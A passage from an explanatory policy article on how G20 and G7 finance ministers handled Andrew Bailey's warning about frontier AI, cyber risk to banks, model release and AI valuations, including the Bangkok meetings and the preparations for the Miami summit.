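Supervisors such as OSFI and the ECB are already using existing rules to press banks to patch faster, which is half of what Bailey wants. Relying on industry regulators doesn't address his other request, about model release, because no bank supervisor has power over a company like OpenAI. The principles can be read as allowing a government to fill that gap, but the ministers left each country to decide alone, and Bailey had asked for action "on a global basis".

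Under the principles, governments should also consider the "opportunity cost" of delayed adoption. In the earlier example, holding back a model for a month would have saved 1,000 banks most of the $200 million they spent on emergency repairs. A government should also count what honest users would lose during that month. The delay would be worthwhile if they lost $50 million, but not if they lost $300 million. This approach is sensible, provided governments also count the banks' repair costs, which the principles don't mention.

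The American position was firmer than the agreed text. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that Washington would press other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Bailey had not asked for a new body, but a host campaigning against AI oversight was unlikely to put his request for safe release at the centre of its meeting.

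### Bangkok in October

The finance ministers and governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said afterwards that almost all of them had come in person, as reported in *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」* (春夏冬, 2026). They discussed the world economy, the financial sector and the finance track's work, according to *蓝佛安出席2026年二十国集团财长和央行行长第三次会议 并举行多场双边会见* (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese report that mentions no joint statement.

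One governor, Pan Gongsheng of China's central bank, did raise Bailey's market warning. He said that volatile government bonds and a growing risk of a fall in AI-related valuations had made the financial system more fragile, 樊 reports. Pan added that modernising financial regulation did not mean loosening it, which sounds like a criticism of the American agenda. Although China had blocked the communiqué in Asheville, Pan's position on AI valuations was closer to Bailey's than the chair's statement was.

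The G7 went further on cyber risk at a separate meeting in Bangkok. Its finance ministers and governors discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risk in finance and how to prepare for it together, according to the French presidency's communiqué, quoted in Radiocor's *G7*. On 16 October Katayama said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis without touching real systems. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, writes that the ministers had approved the exercises, but the quoted part of the communiqué mentions only a discussion. The ministers had not announced a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

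Such an exercise could test the part of Bailey's scenario that no bank can rehearse alone. If the same attack stopped payments at banks in London, New York and Tokyo on a Friday afternoon, officials would have to decide who calls the cloud company, whether to keep payment systems open late and what to tell the public before markets open on Monday.

This work began before the letter. In May, the G7's finance ministers agreed to exchange more information about models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). In June, the G7's leaders called for regulators, banks and technology companies to coordinate, and gave finance ministers the job of examining AI's risks and opportunities in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

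The United States belongs to both the G7 and the G20, so it was evidently willing to discuss the cyber risk somewhere. Trust is one likely reason for preferring the G7. A useful exercise shows where each country's banks are weakest, and few Western governments would want to reveal that to Russia's finance minister. But the G7 leaves out China, India, Brazil and most of the other countries whose banks use the same software and cloud companies.

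### Preparing for the Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their personal representatives, known as *sherpas*, negotiate the leaders' declaration in advance and discussed a draft in Washington in early October, according to Коммерсантъ's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The Russian sherpa, Denis Agafonov, briefed reporters afterwards, and the article's headline says everything was going to plan.

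Later talks went less smoothly. A meeting that Secretary of State Marco Rubio hosted in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October also ended without a joint communiqué, according to *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had reported that the United States was stripping down the G20's agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for Presidents Trump and Xi to meet.

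AI will probably come up in Miami. It is a subject of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of essays for the summit by more than 20 world leaders and others. If the declaration follows the Chapel Hill text, it will focus on innovation, with little on the release of models. A conversation between Trump and Xi could matter more for Bailey's request than the declaration, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. An agreement between the two governments to test models before release would cover most of the developers he is worried about.

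### Did the ministers pass over the warning?

People who know the G20 could reply that such statements never go much further. Officials from about 20 governments have to accept every sentence, so they settle on general phrases. They usually negotiate most of the text before ministers arrive, and Bailey's letter is dated the Friday before a Monday meeting, which left almost no time to add anything. Finance ministers also have good reason not to sign a statement that AI shares are too expensive, since it might start the sell-off that Bailey wants to avoid.

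G20 officials had known about these risks for months when they drafted the Asheville text, so the timing explains less than it seems to. Bailey had warned about leverage and valuations in April, the G7 had discussed Mythos in May, and the ESRB had published its own warning in July.

The ministers are more specific on other subjects. In the same statement, they ask countries to extend the opening hours of large-value payment systems and to use the ISO 20022 data format. They also mention scam compounds and Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children. The hosts were willing to publish four paragraphs that China had rejected, so they could presumably have included a sentence on frontier AI and cyberattacks even if China had objected, and China had given no sign that it would.

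The ministers' silence on AI valuations is therefore the easiest to excuse. Their silence on model release looks more like disagreement, at least on the American side. Their omission of cyber risk is the hardest to explain as diplomatic caution, because the G7 members in Asheville had already agreed elsewhere that it needed attention. In paragraphs 15 and 16, the ministers look forward to six pieces of work from the FSB, including one on stablecoins and one on emergency funding for failing banks. Only the guidance for firms that use AI concerns the technology. The ministers could have asked for a seventh piece, on attackers' use of frontier AI, without committing any government to act on it.
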